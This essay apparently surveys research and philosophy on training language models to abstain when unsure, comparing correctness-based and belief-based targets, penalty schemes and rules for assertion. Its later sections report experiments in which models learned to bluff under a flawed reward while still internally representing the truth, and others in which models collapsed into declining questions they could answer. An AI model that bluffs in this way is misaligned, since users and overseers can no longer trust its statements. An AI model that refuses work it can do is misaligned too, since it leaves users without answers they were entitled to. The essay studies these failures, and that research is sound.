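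| Same method, abstentions scored −1 | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| TruthRL | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

Compared with prompting only, TruthRL cut errors by 24 points, while right answers rose by 8 and abstentions by 16. About a third of the drop in errors therefore came from answering better. The results without web pages are better evidence about declining, because errors fell from 44.5% to 16.3% while right answers fell only from 40.1% to 38.7%, so the model was mostly declining questions it would have got wrong.

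On a subset of hard questions that almost no method got right, the TruthRL model declined 84.5% and got the rest wrong, while some of the other models were wrong nearly every time. This subset can't show over-abstention, because the model would have got hardly any of these questions right anyway. The TruthRL model also made fewer high-confidence errors than the original model. This suggests correctness labels can reduce confident errors, but training also raised the model's confidence overall, so the high-confidence answers before and after training come from different sets of questions.

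The method depends heavily on the judge. When the researchers replaced the larger model with a simple rule for marking answers, the trained model gave almost no right answers and declined about 96% of the questions. One likely reason is that the rule marked correct answers as wrong when their wording differed from the key, which made answering seem worse than declining.

It is also unclear how well a developer can control how cautious this training makes a model. In the original experiments, changing the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5 raised the share of declined questions from 15% to 34%. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang and colleagues made the same change for three models on three sets of questions without web pages, and the share declined varied by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine cases.

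*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewards of this kind can also fail badly, by training a model to decline questions it can answer. If *p* is the probability that the model answers, each adjustment to *p* is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). Training on hard questions lowers *p*, and because the model uses much the same internal signals for easy questions, *p* falls on those too. Once *p* is close to zero, the adjustments are tiny and the model keeps declining. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but its effect shrinks by the same factor.

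Che and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, training it on a mix of questions where answering every one would lose points on average. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering on a set of 500 easier questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. TruthRL may have avoided this collapse because its training questions were easier for its models. Che and colleagues recommend training a model to answer every question and report its confidence, with correctness labels for both, and applying a confidence threshold only when the model is in use. This method uses the same labels as the correctness target, but the decision to decline depends on the model's confidence, as it does under the belief target.

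### Acting on facts the model cannot see

The main objection to the correctness target, raised earlier with the hundred invented questions, is that it requires a model to act on facts it has no access to. If nothing inside the model distinguishes a confident error from a confident right answer, the labels can't teach it to tell them apart. Unlike a correctness label, the negligence standard allows for this.

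Defenders of the correctness target can reply that a model can be trained to use signs that tend to accompany errors, even without access to the fact itself. Suppose a model is equally confident about the birthplaces of famous and minor poets but is wrong far more often about the minor ones. Training on correctness labels could teach it to decline more questions about minor poets, because more of those answers would be labeled wrong. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models have useful signs of this kind that their confidence doesn't already reflect.

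The reply also has some theoretical support. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) considers a detector that has to work out whether a language model ever produces false statements. It proves that the task is impossible in most cases if the detector learns only from true statements, because a statement missing from the examples might be false or might just not have come up yet. If the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, the task is always possible. Pretraining text, at least in idealised form, resembles the set of only true statements, and correctness labels add the labelled false ones.

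However, the positive result sets no limit on how many examples the detector may need, and it assumes that the detector will eventually receive a label for every possible statement. A model trained to abstain faces questions that nobody has labelled, so the labels help only if its errors on those questions resemble the errors it made in training.

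## The case for using correctness labels to train honesty

Some researchers who want a model to be honest about what it knows still train it on correctness labels. They agree that honesty concerns what the model believes, but nobody can read its beliefs directly, and whether its answers are right is the best evidence available. A mathematical argument also supports the approach. Training can only teach a model to respond to what it can detect, so a model trained on correctness labels may end up acting on its own confidence anyway. If so, training on correctness produces much the same model as training on beliefs.

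### Accuracy as a stand-in for knowledge

Yang and colleagues take their definition of honesty from the *Analects* of Confucius, in which an honest model answers the questions it knows and admits that it doesn't know the rest. It is hard to determine what a model knows, because most developers keep their pretraining text private, and even a model that has seen a fact may fail to use it when answering a question. Yang and colleagues therefore instead check whether the model can answer a question correctly.

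This substitution rests on two assumptions. One is that models rarely give a wrong answer when they have the right one, unless a prompt or special training pushes them to. The other is the hypothesis that a wrong answer to a general-knowledge question is more likely to be something the model made up than a false belief it has learned. Yang and colleagues don't extend this hypothesis to tests like TruthfulQA, whose questions target popular misconceptions. Even if the hypothesis holds, which a later section examines, many wrong answers may still be learned false beliefs. In the example of the hundred questions, the hypothesis is true because the model is unsure of 28 of its 38 wrong answers, but it is confident in the other 10, more than a quarter of its errors.

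Yang and colleagues compare three ways of turning ten sampled answers per question into training examples:

- **Absolute** is the threshold method described earlier, here with a threshold so low that one right answer in ten makes a question count as known.
- **Confidence** splits the questions in the same way but puts a statement of confidence before each correct answer, based on the share of the ten that were right. One version uses numbers ("about 90% confident") and another uses words.
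- **Multisample** keeps all ten answers as separate examples and replaces the wrong ones with "I don't know". A question with nine right answers gives nine examples of answering and one of declining.

Absolute is far from the belief target, because it trains the model to state the correct answer outright even if the model guessed it only once in ten tries.

To measure the results, they use two scores. The prudence score looks at questions that the model failed before training and still doesn't get right, and gives the share that it now declines. The over-conservativeness score is the measure of over-abstention described earlier, the share of formerly right answers that the model now withholds. Their honesty score is the average of prudence and 100 minus over-conservativeness, so a model that never declines gets 50. These are the results for Llama 2 Chat 13B after training on 8,000 questions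 from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, in percent:

| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 71.5 |
| Prompting only | 33.8 | 12.5 | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| Absolute | 47.7 | 9.9 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
| Confidence, in numbers | 61.1 | 12.4 | 74.4 | 69.8 |
| Confidence, in words | 58.9 | 10.7 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
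| Multisample | 67.7 | 15.9 | 75.9 | 68.9 |

The methods that use how often the model was right do better than Absolute, which uses only whether it was ever right. But the honesty score depends on the hypothesis about errors, since a model that sincerely stated a false belief would get a lower prudence score and therefore a lower honesty score.

The training also carried over to other kinds of questions. Yang and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which the model could not have known about. The Multisample model declined 86% of them and the Absolute model 34%. The Multisample model declined only 9% of another 1,000 questions that the original model could answer, so it had learned something more general than which trivia questions it gets wrong. But questions about recent papers look different from trivia, so the model may have been reacting partly to the unfamiliar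 subject.

### Why the labels can teach a model to follow its confidence

Fine-tuning minimises a quantity called cross-entropy. For each training example, the model incurs a cost of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the text it should have produced. Consider a group of questions that look alike to the network, in the sense that nothing in its activations separates them. The network has to give all of them the same probability *q* of "I don't know". If the model answered a share *e* of them wrongly, that share carries the label "I don't know", and the average cost of the decision whether to answer is

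−*e* ln *q* − (1 − *e*) ln(1 − *q*)

The loss is lowest when *e*/*q* = (1 − *e*)/(1 − *q*), which means *q* = *e*. The network therefore does best by giving "I don't know" a probability equal to the error rate among questions it can't tell apart. Kalai and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why pretraining produces calibrated models. They argue that if raising or lowering the probability of a whole class of outputs would reduce the loss, training has not yet reached a minimum.

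In the hundred-question example, a network that can only distinguish confident questions from unsure ones has an error rate of 10/60 = 1/6 on the confident questions and 28/40 = 7/10 on the unsure ones. If it always gives the likelier response, it answers the confident questions and declines the unsure ones, which matches the belief target with a 50% threshold. If it samples, it does not match that target. The ten confident errors raise the probability of declining a confident question from zero to 1/6, which is too little to change the likelier response. On all 22 questions where the label conflicts with the model's confidence, the trained model's response follows its confidence.

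A network that can also detect other signs of error, such as the minor poets in the earlier example, will learn to act on them. Those who defend correctness labels on grounds of honesty can say that the network is then acting on a better-informed belief about its own chances of being right. The head-to-head comparisons discussed later address whether the labels teach models more than their confidence already contains.

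The derivation assumes that the network doesn't just memorise its failures and that new questions resemble the training ones. It also treats whether to answer as a single choice, but models usually build a response one token at a time, so "I don't know" competes separately with each possible first word of an answer. If the model gives declining a 45% probability and splits the other 55% between two names, it may decline even though answering is more likely overall.

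A developer can also move the threshold. If each "I don't know" example counts *λ* times as much as an example of answering, the same calculation gives

*q* = *λe* / (*λe* + 1 − *e*)

which is above one half when the model's accuracy on the group is below *λ*/(1 + *λ*). With *λ* = 9, the probability of declining a confident question in the example rises from 1/6 to 9/14, and the model declines those too.

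### Setting the threshold with a penalty

Reinforcement learning sets the same threshold with the scoring described earlier, in which a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and an error loses *λ*. These are the totals for the example:

| | Right | Wrong | Points for answering, *λ* = 1 | Points for answering, *λ* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 confident questions | 50 | 10 | 40 | −40 |
| 40 unsure questions | 12 | 28 | −16 | −240 |

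With a penalty of 1, the best policy is again to answer the 60 and decline the 40. With a penalty of 9, the threshold for answering is 90%. The model's confident answers are right only 83% of the time, so the best policy is to decline all 100 questions. The model would give up 50 correct answers because it can't distinguish them from the ten wrong ones. It would do better if it could divide the 60 into 30 questions with 29 right answers and 30 with 21. It would then answer only the first 30, earning 29 − 9 = 20 points, because answering the others would lose 60.

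A penalty for wrong answers gives correctness labels an adjustable threshold for declining, which R-Tuning's relabelled examples lack. *TIAR* (2026) objects that the usual penalty of 1 treats all questions as equally hard. It proposes a reward of 1 − 2*p* for declining, where *p* is the model's chance of answering correctly, so that the reward rises as the model's attempts fail more often. But if a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, an attempt earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so declining is still the better choice only when *p* is below 50%. The proposal strengthens the incentive on very hard and very easy questions but leaves the threshold unchanged.

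The alternative that Che and colleagues recommend, in which the model always answers and reports its confidence *c*, needs a way to reward the report. A scoring rule is proper if the report with the highest expected score is the true probability. One example is the Brier score, 1 − (*y* − *c*)², where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected value is

1 − *p*(1 − *c*)² − (1 − *p*)*c*²

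The slope of this expression in *c* is 2(*p* − *c*), so the score is highest when *c* = *p*. The rule also rewards a model for distinguishing questions it is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong. In the example, a model that reports 62% for every question is calibrated and scores 0.764 on average, while one that reports 83% when it is confident and 30% when it is unsure scores 0.833.

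This matters for honesty because the model gains nothing by overstating its confidence, even though *y* comes from the answer key. However, *p* is the actual frequency of right answers. A model with 95% internal confidence in answers that are right 83% of the time would learn to report 83%, so the training corrects errors in the model's confidence as well as dishonesty in how it reports that confidence.

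Reporting confidence and declining below a threshold are closely related. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows the connection for RLCR, an earlier method that adds a Brier penalty to the reward for a right answer. Suppose a model reports confidence *c* in an answer, and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A developer grades the model at every threshold *t* between 0 and 1, treating it as answering whenever *c* is at least *t*. A right answer scores 1 − *t*, a wrong one −*t* and an abstention 0. The total over all thresholds is *cy* − *c*²/2. Doubling it gives 2*cy* − *c*², which equals RLCR's reward, *y* − (*y* − *c*)². In effect, RLCR grades the model's choice to answer or abstain at every threshold at once.

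### Whether models follow the threshold

Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the confidence threshold, *t*, in the question. The tester would tell the model that an error loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points and that it should answer only if its confidence is above *t*, the point at which answering and declining have the same expected score. A single model could then be best at every level of caution, which is impossible when tests don't state their thresholds. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it declines whenever its chance of being right is below the stated threshold. A tester can check this by comparing the model's accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, without asking it for a confidence figure.

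Telling the leading models of 2025 that they would lose points for wrong answers did little to make them say "I don't know". In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told eleven of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. On tests of grade-school maths, medicine and graduate-level science, the models typically declined under 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, whatever the penalty.

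Mohamadi and colleagues then applied the penalty during training, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They first trained a small model on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, 84% of the model's answers were right. With a penalty of 1, it declined to answer about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and 95% of the answers it gave were right. With a penalty of 10, more than 99% of its answers were right.

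They repeated the experiment with a larger model on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of all problems, while abstentions rose from almost none to 34%. Judging from the totals, the model trained without a penalty would have solved roughly three quarters of the problems that the model trained with the penalty declined. This is roughly what the theory predicts, at least on average, because a penalty of 10 implies a threshold of 91%, so a model with a 75% chance of success should decline.

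Each of these models was trained with one fixed penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on MATH with varying penalties stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalty, compared with 34 for the separately trained models.

He and colleagues trace a similar failure in an earlier method to a detail of GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that TruthRL uses. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, then divides the result by the spread (the standard deviation). Suppose four of eight replies are wrong and four are abstentions. With a penalty of 1, the average is −0.5 and the spread is 0.5, so the wrong answers get −1 and the abstentions get +1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the spread is 4.5, so the replies get the same scores and the larger penalty has no effect.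 Che and colleagues show that when the model answers so rarely that a group contains at most one answer, this division turns every penalty into a penalty of 1. A developer who chose a penalty of 4.5, for a confidence threshold of 82%, would then be training the model to answer at any confidence above 50%.

He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, more so as training went on, to keep the largest penalties from dominating. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy when it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

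The last figure is short of the 90% set in the prompt, and the model did much worse on obscure facts. On a version of SimpleQA, its accuracy was on average 38 percentage points below the stated threshold, compared with 39 for a model trained with no penalty. The model trained with the penalty declined more of these questions, but nearly all the answers it gave were wrong. It was trained on maths problems and multi-step factual questions, so it may have learned to recognise when a calculation is going wrong better than when it doesn't know a fact.

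### When the penalty is too high

The derivations describe the best policy for a given reward, but training doesn't always reach it. In the puzzle experiments, the model trained with a penalty of 10 temporarily declined 97% of the easier puzzles before it recovered, and the model trained with a penalty of 20 ended by declining everything.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tried to predict when this happens. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that got 70% of its answers to grade-school maths problems right, and trained it with four different penalties. At 70% accuracy, answering everything breaks even when the penalty is 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. After 100 training steps, the results on 500 new problems were:

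| Penalty | Threshold it implies | Share of problems declined |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

As the penalty rose, the model switched from answering nearly everything to declining nearly everything. If it had followed its confidence on each question, it would have declined gradually more. At the highest penalty, it declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At the two lowest penalties, it still answered most of the problems on which its success rate had been below the threshold. It was somewhat selective at a penalty of 2.9, where it declined 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times in eight and 1% of the others.

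The run with a penalty of 2.9 also explains the paper's title. The penalty was above the break-even point, so answering lost points on average at the start and training pushed the model towards declining. But training also improved its maths, and within 40 steps its accuracy when answering passed 75%, after which answering gained points on average. At a penalty of 9.4, the model needed 90% accuracy but reached only about 80% before it stopped answering, which left it with no more attempts to learn from. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret the temporary caution in their puzzle runs as a model learning where to decline, but Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that it was a similar race between learning to decline and learning to answer correctly.

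These results count against the derivation's assumption that a model treats each group of questions separately. Che and colleagues prove that a model with an independent setting for each question would settle close to the right threshold. Real networks share most of their parameters between questions, which is how caution spread from hard questions to easy ones in their experiment. Fine-tuning on fixed labels is less prone to this problem, because the examples of correct answers stay in the training set however cautious the model becomes.

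Bottman and Oblomkov also looked inside models that had stopped giving honest answers, using a different task. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model some facts and rules and asked whether a certain conclusion followed. Training rewarded the model for claiming that it did, even without a valid proof. To get any reward for claiming that it didn't, the model had to list everything that did follow, and a program had to accept the list. When the reward for the second claim was too small given how often the model's lists were valid, the model learned to claim almost every time that the conclusion followed.

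Before this training, the researchers had fitted a probe to the model's activations to tell the two kinds of problem apart. They applied it unchanged to ten models that had learned to bluff. Given one problem of each kind, the probe still ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time. But the activations had shifted, so at its original cut-off the probe classed 55–98% of the false conclusions as true. The models therefore still represented the difference between true and false conclusions, but anyone relying on the original cut-off would have thought that many of the models had come to believe their own bluffs.

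Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded unproved claims on purpose, so their result is evidence about badly designed rewards, not correctness labels in general. They didn't probe the maths models, but the model that Che and colleagues trained into abstaining could still solve the problems it declined. In both cases, training changed what the model said far more than what it could work out. Bottman and Oblomkov found that they could often avoid the bluffing by starting with a reward that favoured the honest claim and reducing it once the model had improved. For abstention, the equivalent would be starting with a low penalty and raising it only after the model's accuracy had passed the new threshold, but they tested the schedule only on the logic task.

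## The case for answering only what the model knows

The correctness target can train a model to state a lucky guess, and the belief target trains it to repeat a confident error. The model doesn't know the answer in either case. A third position is that it should decline both kinds of question, because it should answer only what it knows, and knowing requires both truth and belief.

### Four rules for assertion

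Philosophers have a long-running debate about what entitles a person to assert something, which means flatly stating it as true. Four of the proposed rules, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out, are:

- the truth rule: assert something only if it is true
- the belief rule: assert something only if you believe it
- the knowledge rule: assert something only if you know it
- the reasonable-belief rule: assert something only if it is reasonable for you to believe it

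Timothy Williamson proposed the knowledge rule, most fully in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). Knowing something implies that it is true and, on the usual view, that you believe it, but true belief isn't enough. Someone who reads the right time off a clock that stopped days ago has a true belief and a good reason for it, but doesn't know the time.

Most of the evidence for the knowledge rule comes from ordinary conversation, and Benton's *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion* collects it. If you ask a colleague when the meeting is, she can decline to answer by saying "I don't know", even though you didn't ask what she knows. That makes sense if she needs knowledge to answer. You can also challenge almost any assertion by asking "How do you know?". And it sounds absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't know that it is", even though both halves could be true. Under the knowledge rule, the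 speaker would have to know both halves. But if she knows the second half, it is true, so she doesn't know the first.

Williamson also argued from lotteries. Before anyone has announced the result, it seems wrong to tell a ticket holder flatly "Your ticket did not win", however small the chance of winning. If that is right, no confidence threshold short of certainty entitles a model to give a flat answer based on probability alone. Benton gives this argument little weight because people's judgements about lotteries differ. The argument from challenges is not decisive either. The Encyclopedia points out that a speaker can usually answer "How do you know?" by giving good reasons. It also points out that "Are you sure?" is just as natural a challenge, which by the same logic would support a rule requiring certainty.

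Weiner (2005), in *Must we know what we say?*, argues that a statement need only be true to be proper. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, the argument starts from predictions, which people properly make without knowing that they will come true, and it explains the odd sentences about rain and lotteries by more general rules of conversation. But the truth rule permits lies that happen to be true. Suppose a woman tells a friend that she has a cat at home, unaware that thieves have just taken it. Both the truth rule and the knowledge rule count her statement as improper, but the truth rule would have allowed her to lie and say that she had no cat at home. Defenders of the truth rule answer that a speaker can comply with a rule by accident and deserve no credit for it. A model's lucky guess is a milder case of accidental compliance, since the model has little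 reason to think that the answer is right.

Kent Bach, whom Ball quotes in *Deriving the Norm of Assertion*, holds that the only rule for assertion is to believe what you say. The rule for belief is knowledge, so someone who sincerely asserts a falsehood went wrong in believing it, not in saying it. A defender of the belief target can likewise leave accuracy to earlier training and sincerity to abstention training. Ball finds a gap in a similar argument by Frank Hindriks. The duty to be sincere is a moral duty towards other people, while the duty to believe only what you know concerns how you manage your own beliefs. A speaker can fulfil the first and neglect the second, so together they don't establish a moral duty to assert only what you know. On its own, the belief rule also lets people assert a hunch if they believe it.

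### Asserting what the evidence supports

In *Norms of Assertion*, Lackey (2007) rejects the knowledge rule and defends the reasonable-belief rule. Her best-known example is Stella, a devout teacher who believes in creationism on faith. Stella recognises that the evidence overwhelmingly supports evolution and thinks her job is to teach what the evidence supports, so she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey calls this a selfless assertion, in which the speaker doesn't believe a claim, for reasons unrelated to evidence, but asserts it because she knows the evidence strongly supports it. Many philosophers agree that Stella speaks properly, although she breaks the belief rule and, if knowledge requires belief, the knowledge rule too.

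One reply is that Stella speaks only for her school, as an advertising copywriter speaks for a toothpaste company. Tebben, in *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm*, answers with the case of Bruno, whose depression keeps him from believing that he has a happy future. Bruno considers his loving family and stable job and, earnestly trying to be truthful, tells his wife that he has a happy future. He speaks only for himself. Tebben accepts selfless assertions but keeps the knowledge rule by arguing that knowledge requires commitment to a claim rather than belief in it.

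A language model could be in Stella's position if a reliable document in its prompt gave one birthplace but most of its own samples gave another. Lackey's rule, unlike a strict belief rule, would permit the model to report the document's answer. A lucky guess is different because only the developer, who holds the answer key, has good evidence that the answer is correct.

### Are reasonable mistakes allowed?

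The truth and knowledge rules both forbid confidently asserting something false, even when the speaker has good reason to believe it. Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, argues from experiments that ordinary speakers apply a more lenient standard than either rule.

The experiments began with John Turri, who defends the knowledge rule. In Turri's story, a guest asks Maria, a watch collector, whether she owns a certain Rolex. Her inventory is extremely accurate, but it wrongly lists one. Over 80% of participants said that Maria should not tell her guest that she owns the watch, compared with 3% when the inventory was right. Graham objects that "should" is ambiguous. It can refer to what the rules allow or to what would serve Maria's aims, and anyone who knows that the watch isn't there can see that the answer would defeat her aim of telling the truth. When Marsili and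 Wiegmann asked instead whether Maria *should have* said it, 77.5% approved of her false statement. Reuter and Brössel asked whether she was permitted to say it, and nearly 77% said yes.

Benton argues that such results arise because people confuse an excuse with permission. In another of Turri's stories, Doreen drives at 65 miles an hour in a 55 zone because a mechanic's mistake has left her speedometer reading low. She is plainly speeding, but only about half of the participants said that she was doing anything incorrect. Marsili and Wiegmann tested whether the same confusion explained their results. They gave the 155 people who had sided with Maria the option of saying that she broke a rule inadvertently, but 139 said that she broke no rule. The wording made some difference, since about a quarter chose the excuse in a later version that avoided talk of rules. Graham concludes that the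 best assertions express knowledge but that permissible ones require less, and allows that new studies could overturn this.

Graham's distinction is useful for abstention training, where nobody needs to decide whether to blame the model. A developer with an answer key is like Turri's participants, who know that the watch isn't there and can say what would be best. The model is like Maria, who has only the inventory. Knowledge reasonably describes what the developer wants, but the model can act only on the evidence it has.

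*I-CALM* (2026) tries to apply Williamson's rule, citing it as a reason to treat abstention as an obligation not to mislead people. The method asks the model for its confidence and tells it in the prompt how much a right answer, an error and an abstention are worth, so the model still decides by its confidence rather than by whether it knows.

### What the rules imply for the disputed questions

The four rules give different verdicts on confident errors and lucky guesses:

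| Rule | Confident error | Lucky guess |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Decline | Answer |
| Belief | Answer | Decline |
| Knowledge | Decline | Decline |
| Reasonable belief | Answer if the evidence supported it | Decline |

The reasonable-belief rule allows some confident errors and not others, depending on their source. It allows the model to give the wrong birthplace if every available text repeats the same misprint, because the model's evidence supports that answer, but not if the model has merely confused two poets.

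The verdicts on lucky guesses assume that a model doesn't believe an answer if its confidence in it is low. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, accept the belief rule but think that belief requires very little confidence. In their example, Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. If someone asks who will win, "I think Claire will win" and "It'll be Claire" are both natural answers, although her chance is only one in four. They suggest that believing and asserting both trade accuracy against informativeness, so an informative enough answer can be proper on weak evidence. On this view, a model could state its leading guess at 30% confidence, and the belief rule would permit many lucky guesses.

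Under the usual, stronger notion of belief, the knowledge rule would have the model answer at most 50 of the hundred invented questions, the ones on which it is confident and right. The model would then make no errors, but it would withhold the 12 lucky guesses, and it would have to recognise its ten confident errors. If it can detect only its own confidence, it learns from these labels to decline questions it is confident about one time in six and questions it is unsure about every time. If it decides by sampling, it answers about 50 questions and gets 83% of those right, compared with 73% for correctness labels. The improvement comes entirely from removing the lucky guesses. It disappears if the model always chooses its most likely response, as did the gap between the other two targets.

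### Which rule language models apply to speakers

The belief rule and the reasonable-belief rule give different results for Stella. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested which rule language models apply. It used Moore's paradox (after the philosopher G. E. Moore), which concerns sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Like the version about knowledge, such a sentence can be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it.

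The researchers tested eleven open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5. They first asked the models whether such sentences made sense when a speaker called Robin sincerely stated them. Overall, the models accepted them less often than ordinary sentences and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. When Robin was instead reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and adding her own comment, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning on and by 40 with it off. For ordinary sentences, the same change in scenario raised acceptance by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

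They then described twelve situations and had each model rate how likely Robin was to do each of four things: assert a claim, deny it, say she didn't know, or say the paradoxical sentence. In one kind of situation, Robin has good engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Nearly every model expected her to say that the skywalk was not safe, in line with her belief, although she could, like Stella, assert what the evidence supports. Across all the situations, three of the four model families matched a belief rule more closely than a rule requiring justification. The fourth, K2, matched both equally when it reasoned first.

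However, the models didn't apply the belief rule consistently. When Zheng and colleagues gave them the paradoxical sentence and asked what situation Robin might be in, many included the skywalk case, even though they had rated her as unlikely to say the sentence there. Reasoning made these mismatches more common. In two of the model families, more than 89% of the reasoning transcripts mentioned Moore by name, so the models may have been recalling a famous puzzle instead of working out what Robin could say.

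The study didn't test the knowledge rule, and all its questions were about Robin. A model can judge correctly what Robin may say and still make up a birthday when a user asks for one. It is also debatable whether a model's own answers count as assertions. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge as a cooperative speaker. If models lack that ability, the rules don't apply to them directly, but a developer can still use one of the rules as a standard for answers that users will take as assertions.

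### How lucky guesses get into the labels

A developer who wants to train on what the model knows has to keep lucky guesses out of the questions marked "known". How many get in depends on how the developer turns samples into labels. If each of *n* independent samples is right with probability *p*, the probability that at least *k* of them are right is

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *n*

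where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* samples out of *n*. For at least one right answer in ten, this simplifies to 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. With *p* = 0.2, that is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89. The table gives the chance that a question counts as known under four rules:

| Chance that a sample is right | One sample, right | At least 1 in 10 | At least 5 in 10 | At least 9 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
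| 0.2 | 20% | 89% | 3% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | 62% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 80% | over 99.9% | 99% | 38% |

A single-sample rule labels a fifth of the questions in the first row as ones to answer, but its mistakes partly cancel out. By the calculation in the previous section, a model trained on many such questions learns to decline them with a probability of 80%, so declining is its most likely response. The one-in-ten rule, which Yang and colleagues use in their Absolute method, errs only toward answering. It labels just 11% of these questions "I don't know", so the model learns to answer them. Under this rule, the model would learn to answer any group of similar questions on which more than about 7% of its samples are right. Under the five-in-ten rule, that threshold is about 45%.

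The problem is worse with multiple-choice questions. A model that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, so the one-in-ten rule would count 94% of those questions as known, and the five-in-ten rule would count 8%.

These rules all use an answer key. Without one, repeated sampling measures only how far the model's answers agree with each other. For example, a model might get each of two questions right in two samples out of ten. On the first question, the other eight samples all name the same wrong town, and on the second they name eight different wrong towns. Scored against an answer key, both questions have an expected accuracy of 20%. But the entropy of the answers is about 0.50 for the first and 2.16 for the second. With an entropy threshold of 1, the belief target would train the model to decline the second question and to give its own answer to the first,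 most likely the wrong town.

If a misconception is completely stable, all ten samples agree and the entropy is zero, just as if the model knew the answer. A hundred samples would measure the agreement more precisely, but only a comparison with something outside the samples can reveal the mistake.

The nine-in-ten rule comes closest to the knowledge rule, because a question passes only if the model's answers are both stable and right. But it would usually reject a question that the model gets right 80% of the time. It can also pass a question that the model gets right by luck, like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. A model that answers "Paris" whenever it doesn't know where a French poet was born will be right ten times out of ten about poets born there. To catch this, the developer would have to check the model's answers about similar poets born elsewhere.

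### Offering a guess as a guess

A model that answers only what it knows will withhold some useful information. Someone tracing a family tree may prefer a likely town to "I don't know", because a parish register can confirm the town or rule it out. Mandelkern and Dorst describe a game-show contestant who is asked when the Seven Years' War started. She says she knows only that it was in the 1700s. The host tells her to guess, and she replies, "The war started in 1760." Her reply seems perfectly proper, although she has just said she doesn't know.

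A defender of the knowledge rule can say that the contestant is guessing, not asserting. Turri, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* explains, ranks speech acts by how much credibility they require, with assertions requiring knowledge, conjectures less and guarantees more. Mandelkern and Dorst object that if we reclassify every weak assertion as something else, the knowledge rule becomes true by definition. Whether or not the contestant's answer counts as an assertion, everyone watching the show knows it is a guess, but a user who asks a model for a birthplace can't tell whether the model is guessing unless it makes that clear.

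So the model can hedge its guess by saying, "It may have been Lyon, but I don't know." Benton observes that an admission of ignorance combines naturally with a hedged claim but not with a flat one. The developer would need to add hedged guesses to the training examples, alongside flat answers and abstentions, much like the answers marked "I am unsure" in the main version of R-Tuning. This would recover some of the value of the 12 lucky guesses, but the model would also give the 28 wrong guesses it is unsure of, since it can't tell the two apart.

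The hedge therefore has to reflect how likely the answer is to be right. In *Wrong with Confidence*, the models' hedges barely separated right answers from wrong ones, so a developer can't rely on the hedging that models already do. A user may also copy the town into the family tree and leave out the "may". A calibrated figure, such as "about a 30% chance", would at least help the user judge how much checking the answer needs.

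Giving a probability also lets users apply their own standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a host who defrosts a curry and is fairly sure, but not certain, that it contains no cheese. It may be acceptable to say "There is no cheese in this curry" to a guest who mildly dislikes cheese, but not to one with a deadly allergy. A developer who sets a single confidence threshold in training has to choose for both guests. If the model instead gives the probability that the curry contains no cheese, each guest can decide whether to eat it.

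## Errors the model is confident about

The model was confidently wrong on ten of the hundred invented questions. The belief target trains it to answer those questions, while the correctness target trains it to decline. How much this difference matters depends on how common such errors are and what causes them.

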